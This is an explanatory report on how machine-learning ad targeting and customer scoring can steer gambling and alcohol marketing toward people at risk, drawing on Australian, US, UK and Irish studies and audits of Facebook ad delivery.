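# AI-personalised marketing of gambling, alcohol and other addictive products to people at risk

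## How personalised marketing works and who is at risk

Personalised marketing uses data about individual people to decide who receives an advert or offer, what it contains and when it arrives. Companies increasingly leave these decisions to machine learning, which is software that finds patterns in past records and uses them to predict what a person will do next. With most products, the worst result of a well-targeted advert is a purchase the buyer regrets. Adverts for gambling, alcohol, nicotine, cannabis where it is legal, and video games that sell randomised prizes can do more harm, because some of the people most likely to respond are already being harmed by the product.

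### Who counts as a person at risk

A person at risk is someone who has, is developing or is recovering from a harmful pattern of gambling, drinking or other addictive use. For gambling, researchers usually rely on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), nine questions about the past twelve months. Some concern behaviour, such as going back another day to win back losses. Others concern consequences, such as guilt or money trouble. Each answer scores from 0 ("never") to 3 ("almost always"), so the total runs from 0 to 27. The regulator for Great Britain explains the bands in the Gambling Commission's *Exploring the relationship between gambling activities and Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI)*:

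| PGSI score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Reports none of the nine symptoms or consequences, however much they gamble |
| 1–2 | Low risk: unlikely to have had adverse consequences |
| 3–7 | Moderate risk: may or may not have had adverse consequences |
| 8–27 | Problem gambling: has had adverse consequences and may have lost control |

The index is a screening tool for surveys. GambleAware (2022), a British charity, cautions that it was not developed for clinical use and that it gives all nine items equal weight. Someone who gave up gambling two years ago also scores 0, the same as someone who has never placed a bet, even though a free bet could do serious harm to the person who gave up.

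The number of people who score 8 or more is disputed. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm* (2026) puts problem gambling at between 1.0 and 1.5 million adults in Great Britain. Dan Waugh, an industry analyst who once worked for the casino and bingo company Rank Group, disagrees. His *Supplementary Written Evidence from Dan Waugh, Partner at Regulus Partners (GAM0012)* notes that an estimate of 1.4 million comes from the Gambling Survey for Great Britain, while an NHS survey for England points to about 350,000. He compared the gambling survey with administrative data on casinos, betting exchanges and the football pools, and found that it overstated participation by up to 694%. This is a real objection to the larger number, though it rests on only three sectors. Waugh accepts that the smaller number is no reason for comfort.

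The standard questionnaire for alcohol is the World Health Organization's Alcohol Use Disorders Identification Test (AUDIT). It has ten questions: three on how often and how much a person drinks, three on signs of dependence, such as being unable to stop drinking after starting, and four on harm, including injuries and memory loss. Each question scores up to 4 points, for a maximum of 40. A score of 8 or more suggests hazardous or harmful drinking, and 20 or more possible dependence.

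A marketing department does not normally have anybody's PGSI or AUDIT score. What it has is a record of what people do.

### From the advertiser's audience to the auction

A gambling or alcohol company can reach people by buying adverts on a platform, such as Facebook or Instagram, or by writing to its own customers. On a platform, the company first chooses who may see an advert, which is called targeting. It sets an age range and a place, and perhaps interests such as football or poker.

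An advertiser can also upload a customer list to an advertising platform. The advertiser's software typically scrambles each email address or phone number into a code, the platform scrambles its own users' details in the same way, and matching codes identify the customers' accounts. The advertiser can then show adverts to those people, exclude them, or have the platform find other users who resemble them. A gambling company could upload a list of its biggest depositors to find more people like them. It could also upload a suppression list, which names people it must not send marketing to. This list should include customers who have self-excluded, meaning they have formally asked gambling services to bar them, but it will not include people who have decided to stop without telling anyone.

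Targeting settles only who is eligible. Jon Loomer, who writes guides for Facebook advertisers, points out that there is no guarantee that anyone in the chosen audience will see the advert, because the advertiser must first win an auction. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs these auctions billions of times a day, according to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*. The highest bidder does not always win. Dotidot's *Meta Ads auction*, a guide from a marketing software company, gives the rough formula:

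total value = (bid × estimated action rate) + ad quality

The bid is the most the advertiser will pay for the result it wants, such as a click, an app installation or a purchase. The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely this user is to produce that result. Ad quality is a score for how well the advert suits its intended audience.

Suppose an online casino bids £40 for each new deposit, its advert's quality term is zero, and a shoe shop's advert has a total value of 30p for every user. If a user has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a deposit, the casino's advert is worth £40 × 0.001, or 4p, so the user sees the shoe advert. If the chance is two in a hundred, the casino's advert is worth 80p and the user sees that instead. The casino may have targeted every adult in the country, but ad delivery, the platform's automated choice of which eligible users see an advert, narrows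 the audience to those more likely to deposit.

In training material quoted in Marin Software's *marketing on facebook how to create value and relevance*, Facebook has promised advertisers that the people "most valuable to you" within an audience are more likely to see an advert, and that the advert should cost less to show to people the platform predicts will find it relevant. This makes advertising more efficient for a shoe shop, but it also means that a gambling company pays less to reach people who find it hard to ignore a betting advert.

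This process can also create a feedback loop. Each deposit that follows an advert can serve as another example for the prediction model, and most examples come from the people who have already been sent the most adverts. A strong early lean towards heavy gamblers could therefore reinforce itself. Outsiders have trouble checking whether this happens on a given platform, because platforms do not publish the models behind the estimated action rate.

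### Scoring a company's own customers

A company can contact its account holders directly, without going through an ad auction. Direct marketing means emails, texts, app notifications and offers sent to a named customer, and the sender can draw on that customer's whole history, including the time of every deposit, stake, win, loss and login. Profiling means using such data to predict a person's traits or behaviour.

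Two common predictions are churn, the chance that a customer will stop buying, and lifetime value, the total revenue the company expects from that customer. To build a churn model, analysts pick a past date, collect data on what each customer did in the weeks before it, and mark which customers then stopped buying. Software identifies the patterns that tended to come before customers stopped and uses them to estimate the probability that each current customer will stop. A lifetime-value model is built in a similar way but predicts future revenue. Marketing staff then use the scores to decide what to send, for instance a bonus for any high-value customer whose churn score has risen. Some companies also estimate uplift, the extra revenue they expect from a customer as a result of sending a promotion.

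Some suppliers sell gambling companies ready-made AI for personalising marketing. In the BBC's *Concern as the gambling industry embraces AI*, the technology company Betby describes AI that predicts which customers are likely to leave and how much revenue each will bring in over time. Betby says the AI also chooses content for each customer based on their past activity, current actions and similarity to other customers.

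Vaughan Lewis, a former gambling executive who advises the industry's trade body, the Betting and Gaming Council, told peers in June 2026 that advertising is mainly about competition between brands. He also listed customer retention and the "reactivation of customers you used to have" among its purposes, according to the corrected transcript in the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Social and economic impact of the gambling industry follow-up* (2026). Reactivation deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the lapsed customers who look most promising are those who used to spend heavily, and some of them stopped because they were trying to recover. Others moved to a rival or lost interest in football, and spending records alone may not show which customers are which.

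### Why a sales forecast can pick out addiction

Neither system needs a field named "addiction", because past heavy use predicts future purchases well and is also a large part of what clinicians and researchers look for when they assess addiction. Samsel, Noaeen and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Generative AI and Foundation Models for Behavioural Health in Online Gambling*, note that screening for problem gambling typically relies on things that are easy to count, namely how often a person gambles, for how long, and how much money they spend. Gambling companies routinely log all of these. Betby's head of AI told the BBC that his company's algorithms use account activity and the frequency, amounts and types of bets, and that the same data can reveal signs of problem gambling. These records can therefore support a model that protects customers or one that sells to them, depending on what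 outcome the developers train it to predict and what the company does with the score.

In a survey by Gemini Research for the Connecticut Department of Mental Health and Addiction Services (2024), problem gamblers reported median spending of $9,534 over the past year, compared with $380 for recreational gamblers. They also took part in about six types of gambling on average, compared with two or three for recreational gamblers. A model that ranked these respondents by expected spending would place problem gamblers towards the top, even if it had no information about harm.

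The time of day when people gamble can also suggest that they are at risk. Danny Cheetham, a former gambler, told the BBC that he used to set alarms for 4am on payday so that he could gamble as soon as his salary arrived, and that by 8am he would be looking for loans. Deposits at that hour are a vulnerability signal, meaning data that suggests a person is at risk, even if nobody has labelled them as one. A member of staff with a duty of care would see them as a reason to phone him, but a model trained only to predict deposits would identify 4am on payday as a good time to send him an offer. Deleting the hour from the data would not help much, because the size and frequency of his deposits would provide much of the same information.

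This argument is limited because heavy spending is an imperfect proxy for harm. A rich person may lose thousands a year without distress, while someone on a low income may be harmed by losses too small to interest a marketing department. A sales model will therefore select some people who are at risk and some who are not. The argument also shows only what such a model could do. Will Prochaska, who leads the Coalition to End Gambling Ads, told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that he worried about AI-driven targeting of people "particularly susceptible to unaffordable losses" and suspected that companies already used it intensively, but he gave no example. His remarks appear in the transcript of *Social and economic impact of the gambling industry follow-up* (2026), which witnesses and members had not had the chance to correct.

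### How much of the money comes from a few people

A company's incentive to target people at risk depends on how much it earns from them. A much-repeated but indirect estimate from the Gemini Research survey is that 1.8% of people in Connecticut produce 51% of the state's sports betting revenue.

In a spring 2023 survey in Connecticut, problem gamblers made up 1.8% of adults but accounted for 21.5% of reported spending on all legal gambling. Their share was 51.0% in sports betting, 36.6% in land-based casinos, 21.4% in online casinos and 12.4% in lottery games. The sports betting figure is based on respondents' estimates of their spending in a typical month. The researchers wrote to a random sample of addresses and received 5,259 completed online questionnaires, a response rate of 11.75%. They identified problem gamblers with the Problem and Pathological Gambling Measure, which is a different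 questionnaire from the PGSI. When they applied an older questionnaire to the same respondents, the problem gambling rate was 1.4%.

The 51% is a share of what people remembered spending, not a figure from company accounts. The sports question also covered bets with out-of-state and underground bookmakers, and respondents weren't asked to give a separate amount for each. The estimate rests on few people, because 1.8% of the sample is about 95 respondents, not all of whom bet on sports. Average spending among problem gamblers was $33,184, more than three times the median, so a handful of very large answers strongly affected the total.

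The 1.8% is a share of all adults, and only about one in ten adults had bet on sports in the past year. In a larger pool of problem gamblers, which included volunteers from an online panel, 72% had done so. If that rate held across the state, problem gamblers would make up roughly one in eight sports bettors. Half the money would then come from about an eighth of the customers, which is still very lopsided, but less so than if it came from one in 56.

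In the survey, a further 4.9% of adults fell into the "at-risk" group, below the threshold for problem gambling, and they accounted for 49.1% of all reported gambling spending. Together the two groups made up 6.7% of adults and accounted for about 70% of that spending. A company that removed every problem gambler from its marketing lists would therefore still find many of its best prospects in the at-risk group.

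The British figures are even less reliable. Prochaska told the peers that 5% of customers generate 60% of gambling profits, and 86% in online gambling. Waugh found that the 86% comes from a University of Liverpool study of 2018 data. It refers to revenue rather than profit, and covers online betting but not online casino games. He traced the 60% to an estimate of money staked, which a think tank then compared with the share of problem and at-risk gamblers in the whole population, including people who never gamble.

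Waugh is persuasive on what the numbers measure, but less so when he argues that they are no cause for concern because an account needed average spending of only £83 a month to enter the top 5%. That is the minimum for a group that accounts for 86% of revenue, so typical spending within it must be well above £83. A ranking by spending cannot show how many of the top 5% are problem gamblers. More useful evidence on that question comes from Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Acting Chief Executive of the Gambling Commission* (2026), a summary of the regulator's letter to a parliamentary committee, which reports that high-spending customers are two to five times more likely to have a debt-related marker. The peers concluded that the industry is "particularly reliant" on a small proportion of higher-spending customers and called for an advertising ban. The government rejected that call, as Tupikova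 (2026) reported in *UK Government Rejects Lords Call for a Gambling Ad Ban*.

Alcohol revenue is similarly concentrated among the heaviest users. *How dependent is the alcohol industry on heavy drinking in England?* (Bhattacharya et al., 2018) estimated that people drinking above the official guideline of 14 units a week accounted for 68% of sales revenue, and the heaviest-drinking 4% of the population for 23%. The study grouped people by units drunk rather than AUDIT scores, so these figures do not measure dependence directly. Brewers sell mostly through shops and pubs and may never learn who their heaviest drinkers are, so they tend to rely more on platforms' predictions than gambling companies do. Delivery apps and supermarkets with loyalty cards, however, hold purchase histories much like those of gambling companies.

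## The Australian study of Facebook adverts shown to people cutting down

Facebook keeps its prediction models private, but researchers can ask people to share the adverts they see. In November 2024 a team led by the University of Queensland published *How Alcohol and Gambling Companies Target People Most at Risk with Marketing* (Hayden, Newton and colleagues, 2024), a study of ten people who had been harmed by alcohol or gambling or were at risk of harm. Some were trying to cut down. The study found that Facebook had labelled the participants as interested in alcohol or gambling, and that more than 200 companies selling those products had uploaded data about them.

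Two Australian bodies paid for the work: the Foundation for Alcohol Research and Education (FARE), which campaigns against alcohol harm, and VicHealth, a health promotion foundation in the state of Victoria. Aimee Brownbill, a co-author, has worked at FARE. These ties matter little for the counts of labels and companies, which come from Facebook's own files, but they are relevant to FARE's account of what the counts mean.

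### A week of adverts from ten people

Usually only the person who receives a Facebook advert can see it, and it disappears as they scroll. Meta runs a public library of adverts, but *Observing “tuned” advertising on digital platforms* (Carah, Hayden and colleagues, 2024) found that non-political adverts stay in it only while the campaign is running. Outside the European Union, the library also gives no information about how advertisers targeted the adverts.

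The Queensland team therefore used data donation, in which volunteers share the adverts they see and the data that platforms hold on them. Each volunteer ran an app on an Android phone for a week. The ADM+S Centre, a national research centre that studies automated decision-making, describes the app in *The Mobile Observation Ad Toolkit*, the privacy policy for a related alcohol project. The app records the screen while a social media app is open, uses image analysis to find the adverts, and saves a screenshot of each one. Volunteers can delete any screenshots they do not want to share.

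The volunteers also gave the researchers Facebook's lists of the interests it had assigned to them and the advertisers that had targeted them. They then went through their adverts with the researchers in an interview, according to ADM+S Centre's *Research reveals Facebook, alcohol and gambling companies target ads at Australians most* (2024). The University of Queensland's *Facebook ads targeting people at risk of harm under scrutiny* (2024) reports eleven participants, while FARE's *Facebook, alcohol and gambling companies target ads at Australians most at risk* refers to ten people who provided their data. Perhaps one person took part without handing over the Facebook files.

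The ten people had 89 interest tags related to alcohol or gambling. A total of 201 alcohol companies and 63 gambling companies had uploaded data about them. One woman, who was trying to reduce her high-risk drinking, had 25 alcohol tags, and 123 alcohol companies had uploaded data about her. Another woman had spent ten years trying to drink less, and 95 alcohol companies had uploaded data about her. A man who was gambling at high-risk levels had 41 gambling tags, and 52 gambling companies had uploaded data about him.

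A few people account for much of these totals. The two women's company counts add up to 218, but the whole study had only 201 alcohol companies, so at least 17 must have uploaded data about both women. Of the 63 gambling companies, 52 had uploaded data about the man. He and the first woman account for 66 of the 89 tags. Some of the other participants may have had quite ordinary files.

The adverts themselves are more direct evidence. One woman was trying to reduce high-risk drinking, and a quarter of the adverts the app captured for her were for alcohol. One man was experiencing gambling harm and had spent a year trying to gamble less, and almost two thirds of the adverts captured for him were for gambling. He often saw 15 or more gambling adverts in a row, presumably with other people's posts in between.

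These cases come from a very small group, and people who are fed up with such adverts may be more willing to join a study about them, so the results cannot show how many Australians have the same experience. But one case is enough to show that gambling adverts can still dominate a person's feed after a year of trying to gamble less.

The participants already knew that their browsing could affect the adverts they saw. But according to CathNews (2024), which summarised a report in The Guardian, they were alarmed to learn that alcohol and gambling companies had shared data about them with Facebook. A participant called Oliver told FARE that he kept seeing alcohol adverts, even when he was looking at second-hand goods on Facebook Marketplace, and that there was "no opt out". Facebook does have a setting for seeing fewer alcohol adverts, which other researchers have tested. A year later, in FARE's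 *Tracked, profiled and targeted*, Oliver said that he had decided not to drink at all and still could not avoid the adverts.

### How a tag differs from an upload

An interest tag is a label Facebook attaches to a person based on what they do. In *The Social Media & Unhealthy Marketing Project*, Robards, Carah and colleagues (2023) explain that tags build up as people follow pages, like posts and visit places with location tracking switched on. Visits to other websites also count if those sites carry Meta's pixel, code that reports activity to Meta. If someone or their friends click on adverts from a betting company, Facebook may add "sports betting" to that person's interests.

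A tag therefore records a connection with a subject, which may not be a wish to buy. FARE's *Data-driven marketing of harmful and addictive products* (2025) warns that a search or comment about getting help with drinking could lead to an alcohol tag, because it contains many of the same words as one about buying alcohol. As evidence, FARE points to people who attended Alcoholics Anonymous or followed support pages and then noticed more alcohol adverts. The explanation is plausible, but these accounts can't show whether the support pages caused the increase, because the same people may also have bought alcohol online in the months before they sought help.

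A company might upload to Facebook a list of everyone who has signed up to its app or bought from its website. One woman had probably not been a customer of all 123 alcohol companies that had her details, and FARE's 2025 report suggests that some might have got them from data brokers or related companies. When a customer scans a supermarket loyalty card at the bottle shop BWS, for example, the purchase data can go to the whole Endeavour Group, which also includes the retailer Dan Murphy's and the delivery service Jimmy Brings. Robards and colleagues add that influencers sometimes upload lists on behalf of the brands they promote.

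Tags and uploads affect later adverts differently. Suppose a man follows a horse-racing page and clicks on two betting adverts, and Facebook then tags him with "sports betting". Any gambling company that selects this interest can now include him in its audience, even if he has never heard of the company. If he opens an account with one of them, that company can upload his email address and aim adverts at him as an existing customer, whatever his tags are. If it also asks Facebook to find people who resemble its customers, Facebook uses his data to help choose which strangers see the company's adverts.

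In both cases the company still has to win the auction, where his earlier clicks can raise Facebook's estimate that he will click again.

A gambling company may not need a tag or an upload to reach likely gamblers, because ad delivery can pick them out even from an audience chosen only by age, gender and location. For *The Australian Ad Observatory Technical and Data Report*, Angus, Obeid and colleagues (2024) collected Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" explanations for more than 330,000 adverts. Age, gender and location were the most common reasons, with interests third. Angus and colleagues describe tags as readable labels for the numerical representations of people's preferences that Facebook's algorithms use. If they are right, deleting the tag "sports betting" might remove the man from audiences that advertisers build around that interest but leave the prediction largely unchanged.

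Uploads are also harder to interpret than FARE's summary suggests. Robards and colleagues could see which companies had uploaded data about a person, but not what the data was or how the company and Facebook used it. Some of the 52 gambling companies could have uploaded a person's details as part of a suppression list, to keep their adverts away from customers who had self-excluded. This explanation is less convincing for the 123 alcohol companies, because formal self-exclusion is mainly a gambling measure.

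FARE's chief executive at the time, Caterina Giorgi, said that the companies "deliberately prey on people who are most susceptible to harm". The study does not establish this, because the researchers saw the results of the companies' choices but not the instructions marketing staff gave or the audiences they selected. A company that uploads all its customers and asks Facebook to optimise for sales could produce the same files without anyone thinking about addiction. The man trying to gamble less would see the same adverts either way, but the difference matters for deciding what to change. A ban on deliberately targeting people at risk would help if staff are doing so, but would leave most of the problem in place if the optimisation does it unprompted.

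### Whether heavier drinkers get more tags

The Queensland study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether ten people without a drinking or gambling problem would have had fewer tags. An earlier study of young people in Victoria gives some idea. Robards and colleagues recruited 204 people aged 16 to 25, who collected 5,169 adverts for alcohol, gambling, and unhealthy food and drinks over two weeks. Of these participants, 83 also downloaded and shared their Facebook advertising data. On average, Facebook had assigned them 787 interests of all kinds, and 194 advertisers had uploaded data about them. Few of those advertisers sold alcohol or gambling:

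| | Highest figure among the ten people in Hayden and colleagues | Average of the 83 young people in Robards and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol tags | 25 | 6.3 |
| Alcohol companies that uploaded data | 123 | 1.5 |
| Gambling companies that uploaded data | 52 | 0.3 |

The table compares the most extreme people in one study with the average in another, which exaggerates the gap. Some of the young people were also under 18, the legal age for buying alcohol and betting in Australia. Age and years spent on Facebook could easily explain a fourfold difference in alcohol tags. An 80-fold difference in alcohol uploads is harder to explain that way, but neither study can rule out that a middle-aged person who orders a lot of wine online and has no drinking problem might also be on dozens of lists.

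The Victorian study also looked for a link between what people consumed and the tags they had. In a FARE press release, Nicholas Carah, one of the project's directors, said there was a "significant association" between alcohol keywords and alcohol use. Young people who drank more had more alcohol-related keywords attached to them. The original report describes the same pattern for both alcohol and unhealthy food, but gives figures only for food. Participants who ate unhealthy food daily had an average of 43 related tags, compared with 38 for those who ate it weekly, 37 for those who ate it monthly and 3 for those who ate it less often.

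This evidence is weaker than it looks. People who ate fast food every day ate it about 30 times as often as those who ate it once a month, but had only six more tags on average. Nearly all of the difference comes from the drop to 3 in the last group, and if that group included only a few of the 83 people, its average could be due to chance. The alcohol result may be stronger, but the food figures don't show how large it is.

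A link between tags and drinking could have other causes. A 24-year-old is likely to drink more than a 16-year-old and has probably had longer to accumulate tags. People who go out a lot may both drink more and post more. Robards and colleagues suggest that Facebook's model "learns" people's consumption habits and reinforces them by assigning interests that advertisers can use. Their data fits the claim about learning habits. Testing whether the model reinforces them would require following the same people over time to see whether new tags led to more adverts, and then to more drinking.

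A single tag is also weak evidence of risk. Facebook told the researchers that it could reach 230,000 Victorians aged 16 to 25 who were interested in wine, about 30% of that age group, and most of them presumably do not drink harmfully. A long list of tags is more informative, especially if it includes particular retailers and brands. Facebook also assigned alcohol tags to five 17-year-olds in the study, who had 41 between them, including "Jim Beam" and "Dan Murphy's". Two alcohol retailers had uploaded data about a 17-year-old.

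### When the adverts arrive

A larger project, the Australian Ad Observatory, collected adverts from Facebook users whether or not they had a problem with alcohol or gambling. Volunteers installed a browser plug-in that recorded the adverts in their news feeds. Angus and colleagues report 728,925 advert sightings over a year from December 2021. About 1% of these (7,568) were of adverts from companies on a list of 263 alcohol producers and retailers.

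Alcohol made up a quarter of one woman's adverts in the pilot, far more than that figure, though the two are not strictly comparable. The Observatory's volunteers used computers, while her adverts came from a phone, and the list left out many small wineries and all bars. Many of the volunteers came to the project through Australia's public broadcaster, so they tended to be older and better educated than Facebook users in general. Even if the true share were five times as high, the woman's share would still be much higher. But 1% is an average over a large group, and some volunteers may have had feeds like hers.

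Carah and colleagues used the Observatory's data to plot one user's alcohol adverts by hour and by date. The adverts became more common later in the day, with peaks at 6pm and after 8pm. They appeared throughout the year, with more around early June. One would expect an evening peak from a system that had learned when this person buys or clicks. However, the chart shows the number of alcohol adverts, not their share of all adverts. If the user mostly opened Facebook after work, adverts for other products might have peaked at the same hours.

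Their second chart avoids this problem. It plots a person's adverts in the order they arrived, as a line that moves one step to the right for each ordinary advert and one step up for each alcohol advert. The line has a steady slope when the mixture is even and climbs steeply during a burst of alcohol adverts, however long the person spends on Facebook. Carah and colleagues plotted two volunteers' adverts this way. Participant A received alcohol adverts at regular intervals among the others, while participant B received two bursts of them early on.

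Two people with the same percentage of alcohol adverts could therefore have had different experiences. The man in the pilot who saw 15 gambling adverts in a row had something like participant B's pattern, which a percentage alone would not have shown. Someone trying to get through an evening without betting could well find a run like that harder to ignore than the same 15 adverts spread over a week, though neither study tested this.

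In *No targets, just vibes*, a paper based on the Victorian study, Carah and colleagues call this process "tuning", a term Brown, Carah and colleagues also use. It means much the same as "ad delivery", but emphasises the whole flow of adverts rather than the choice of any one of them. Rules that only forbid advertisers to select certain interests leave a gap, because a platform can keep adjusting the flow in response to clicks after the advertiser has made its choices.

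The evidence on timing does not yet support campaigners' stronger claims. FARE wrote in its 2025 report that advertising systems automatically take advantage of people's "emotional triggers and moments of heightened susceptibility". The Observatory's charts show when adverts appeared, but not the person's mood or craving at the time. Carah and colleagues did not link the patterns of A and B to how much either of them drank, and they leave the question of whether high-risk drinkers receive a particular kind of sequence for future work. ADM+S Centre's *Findings from the largest collection of online targeted advertising revealed* (2024) does list, among the Observatory's key findings, that alcohol companies use platforms' algorithms to target Australians who drink more frequently than others. That finding would be important if it remained after adjusting for age and time spent on Facebook.

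The pilot's successor could help to settle this. In November 2024 the University of Queensland said that the team would collect adverts from hundreds of Australians over the next three years. The researchers were looking for young people who had received alcohol and gambling adverts, older people who might see scam adverts, voters in marginal electorates, and people planning a pregnancy or raising small children. Many of these recruits will have no difficulty with drinking or gambling, so they could serve as the comparison group that the pilot lacked, but only if the researchers ask every participant how much they drink, gamble and buy online.

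## Audits of who is shown adverts and whether opting out works

The ten Australians' files showed which adverts reached them, but not whether the gambling companies or Facebook had picked these people out. Researchers cannot look inside the platform's models, so they have to infer its part from who is shown which adverts. To do this, they buy adverts themselves, recruit panels of real users, or run automated test accounts. These methods work fairly well for age and sex but much less well for addiction.

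### Buying two adverts at once

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, advertised delivery jobs at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and at Instacart, where more than half were women. Both adverts ran at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so anything that affected them equally would cancel out, such as more men being online that evening or a rival advertiser bidding heavily for women. On Facebook, the Domino's advert was shown to a larger share of men than the Instacart advert in all three runs, and the platform's own choices are the likely cause. This did not happen on LinkedIn.

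The advertiser's instructions still affect the skew. Facebook's skew shrank but did not disappear when the researchers asked it to reach as many people as possible instead of finding people likely to apply. An online casino that pays for deposits is asking the platform to find people likely to deposit, so its adverts would probably be more skewed than those of an awareness campaign. Auditors also need to keep the adverts' placement constant, because Meta's automatic placement otherwise chooses it for each advert. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) therefore restricted its test to the Facebook news feed.

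LinkedIn does not tell advertisers the sex of the people who saw an advert, so the researchers inferred it from location. They used North Carolina voter records to build an audience of men from half the counties and women from the other half. They could then tell each viewer's sex from their county. The same method would in principle work for addiction, with problem gamblers from some counties and other people from the rest. But an auditor would have to give a platform the names of people with a gambling problem and then pay to show them betting adverts, which an ethics committee is unlikely to approve.

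### Who saw adverts for gambling and alcohol

A panel avoids this problem because the researchers only record adverts that people would have seen anyway. For *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023) followed 132 American Facebook users for three months each between November 2021 and September 2022. A browser extension collected the adverts in their desktop news feeds, and the team sorted 32,587 of them by hand. They put gambling and alcohol in a category called "Sensitive: Other", along with products such as weight-loss programmes. This category contained 631 adverts, about 2% of those sorted.

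To isolate the platform's effect on who saw adverts, the team separately analysed the roughly one-fifth of adverts whose buyers had kept Facebook's default setting, which made every adult in the United States eligible to see them. The advertiser's targeting cannot explain a skew in who saw these adverts.

Participants born before 1980 saw more of the adverts that the study classed as problematic, a category that also includes scams, clickbait and financial products. The share of these adverts in their feeds was 5.1 percentage points higher than in younger participants' feeds. Among untargeted adverts the gap was 7.7 points, so delivery contributed to the skew. The two figures do not show how much of the skew delivery caused, because they describe different sets of adverts.

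For the category that included gambling and alcohol, however, Ali and colleagues found no significant difference by age, sex, race or education, either overall or among the untargeted adverts. The study therefore does not show that Facebook steered gambling adverts towards any of these groups, but nor is it good evidence that Facebook showed them evenly. The category had fewer than five adverts per participant, of which perhaps one was untargeted. Opposite differences within the category could also have cancelled out, for example if betting adverts went mostly to men and weight-loss adverts mostly to women.

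The study shows that companies selling these products targeted their adverts more narrowly than sellers of ordinary products. The median advert in the category had an eligible audience of 50 million people, compared with 118 million for ordinary products. About a quarter of the adverts used lookalike audiences, where the advertiser supplies a list of example people and the platform picks others who resemble them, so both help choose the audience.

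More recent figures from Ireland suggest that the mixed category did hide a difference between men and women. EU law now requires large platforms to publish a library of their adverts with the age and sex of the people reached. Petrovskaya, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Gambling adverts on social media reach 2.3 times more men than women*, used Meta's library to examine 411 adverts from 24 gambling companies in early 2025. Of these, 74% were open to all genders, 22% were for men only and none were for women only. Added up across the adverts, they reached 12.7 million accounts belonging to men and 5.5 million belonging to women. (Ireland has about 5 million people, so many accounts appear in the total more than once.)

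Without the men-only adverts, the figure for men falls to 11.0 million, still twice the figure for women. The way the platform delivers adverts probably explains some of this gap, but a company that uploads a mostly male customer list and ticks "all genders" would get a similar result.

Even a perfect breakdown by age and sex would reveal little about whether the people an advert reached had an addiction. Irish men aged 25 to 34 have one of the country's higher rates of high-risk gambling, but Petrovskaya and colleagues cite a rate of 1.3% for them. A company could reach a large number of these men, and the library would show the same figures whether many or almost none of them were problem gamblers. The library's "reach" figure also counts each account once per advert, so someone who scrolls past the same free bet fifteen times in an evening is counted once.

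The library is much better at showing whether a banned advert ran. *Widespread Suspected Illegal Advertising of Paid Loot Boxes and Social Casino Games* used it to find 1,574 suspected illegal adverts in Belgium for casino-style games and games that sell randomised prizes.

### Whether "See less" works

Participants in Ali and his colleagues' panel disliked 44% of the sensitive adverts they rated, compared with 29% of ordinary ones. Facebook offers a "See less" button for particular topics. It says that users who choose this will see fewer adverts about the topic and that advertisers will no longer be able to target them by an interest in it, but warns that some adverts may still appear.

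*Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) tested the "See less" button in early 2024 with 201 people and 3,868 adverts. The topics were parenting and body weight, so the results apply to alcohol and gambling only by analogy. Participants sent in adverts from their feeds in three rounds about a week apart. In the second round, the researchers asked a randomly chosen group to press "See less" for their topic. The table shows the average share of adverts related to the topic, counting partly related adverts as half.

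| Topic and group | First round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, pressed "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, did not press it | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Body weight, pressed "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Body weight, did not press it | 2.9% | 16.1% |

Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, but on both topics the people who pressed the button did better than those who did not. Only 46 people pressed it for parenting and 28 for body weight, and each person supplied at most 22 adverts over the whole study. The button may have a modest effect that an experiment of this size could not detect, so Castleman and Korolova go a little too far in calling it ineffective.

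A modest effect would be little use to someone trying to quit, though. Among people who asked for fewer adverts about body weight, the share of such adverts they saw tripled. This is probably because the researchers had told participants who saw no adverts on their topic to visit related websites, such as WeightWatchers, which report visits to Meta. Something similar could happen to someone who presses "See less" for gambling and then checks the odds on a match.

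Weak evidence also suggested that the button works worst for the people a platform considers most interested in a topic. Among those who pressed it for parenting, the share of parenting adverts rose slightly for women aged 25 to 45 and fell from 19% to 4% for everyone else. This comparison involved few people and only just passed the study's lenient test of significance, and there was no such pattern for body weight. If the same pattern held for betting, the button would reduce betting adverts for people who see few of them but not for those who see many.

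Facebook's explanations of why participants saw an advert gave them little help in finding another setting to change. For most of the related adverts shown a week after the button was pressed, Facebook gave only generic reasons, such as the participant being an adult in the United States.

### How Meta's system has changed

The panel study describes an older version of Facebook's advertising system. Between 2022 and 2024 Meta removed thousands of the categories that advertisers could select, and it now encourages them to use Advantage+ audience, which finds likely customers from past purchases, browsing and the behaviour of similar users. Castleman and Korolova ran their test after Meta had introduced this system, and they suspect it explains why "See less" had so little effect, since removing an interest makes no difference if the advertiser never selected one. This is a reasonable guess,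 but they could not check it because they could not see which adverts used the system.

Meta has also begun to correct some of the skew that auditors found. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, it built a Variance Reduction System for housing adverts, which it later extended to jobs and credit. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works. The system compares each group's share of an advert's views with that group's share of all the adverts shown to the eligible audience in the past thirty days. It then takes half the sum of the differences:

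variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each account for half of the eligible views but men get 40% of an advert's views and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 0.1. A tenth of the views would have to move from women to men to match the eligible split. While the campaign runs, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to reduce the variance. Imana and colleagues ran the same adverts with and without the system and found that it reduced the variance, but that each advert reached fewer people for the same money.

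This correction is not required for gambling or alcohol adverts. Advertisers can opt in, according to *Into the Unknown* (2026), but balancing a casino's adverts between men and women would not help a person at risk, who needs to see fewer of them. The system is relevant to gambling because it indicates that Meta can measure who receives an advert and adjust its bids in response, once it has a label for the group and a legal reason to act.

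### Adverts that do not count as adverts on TikTok

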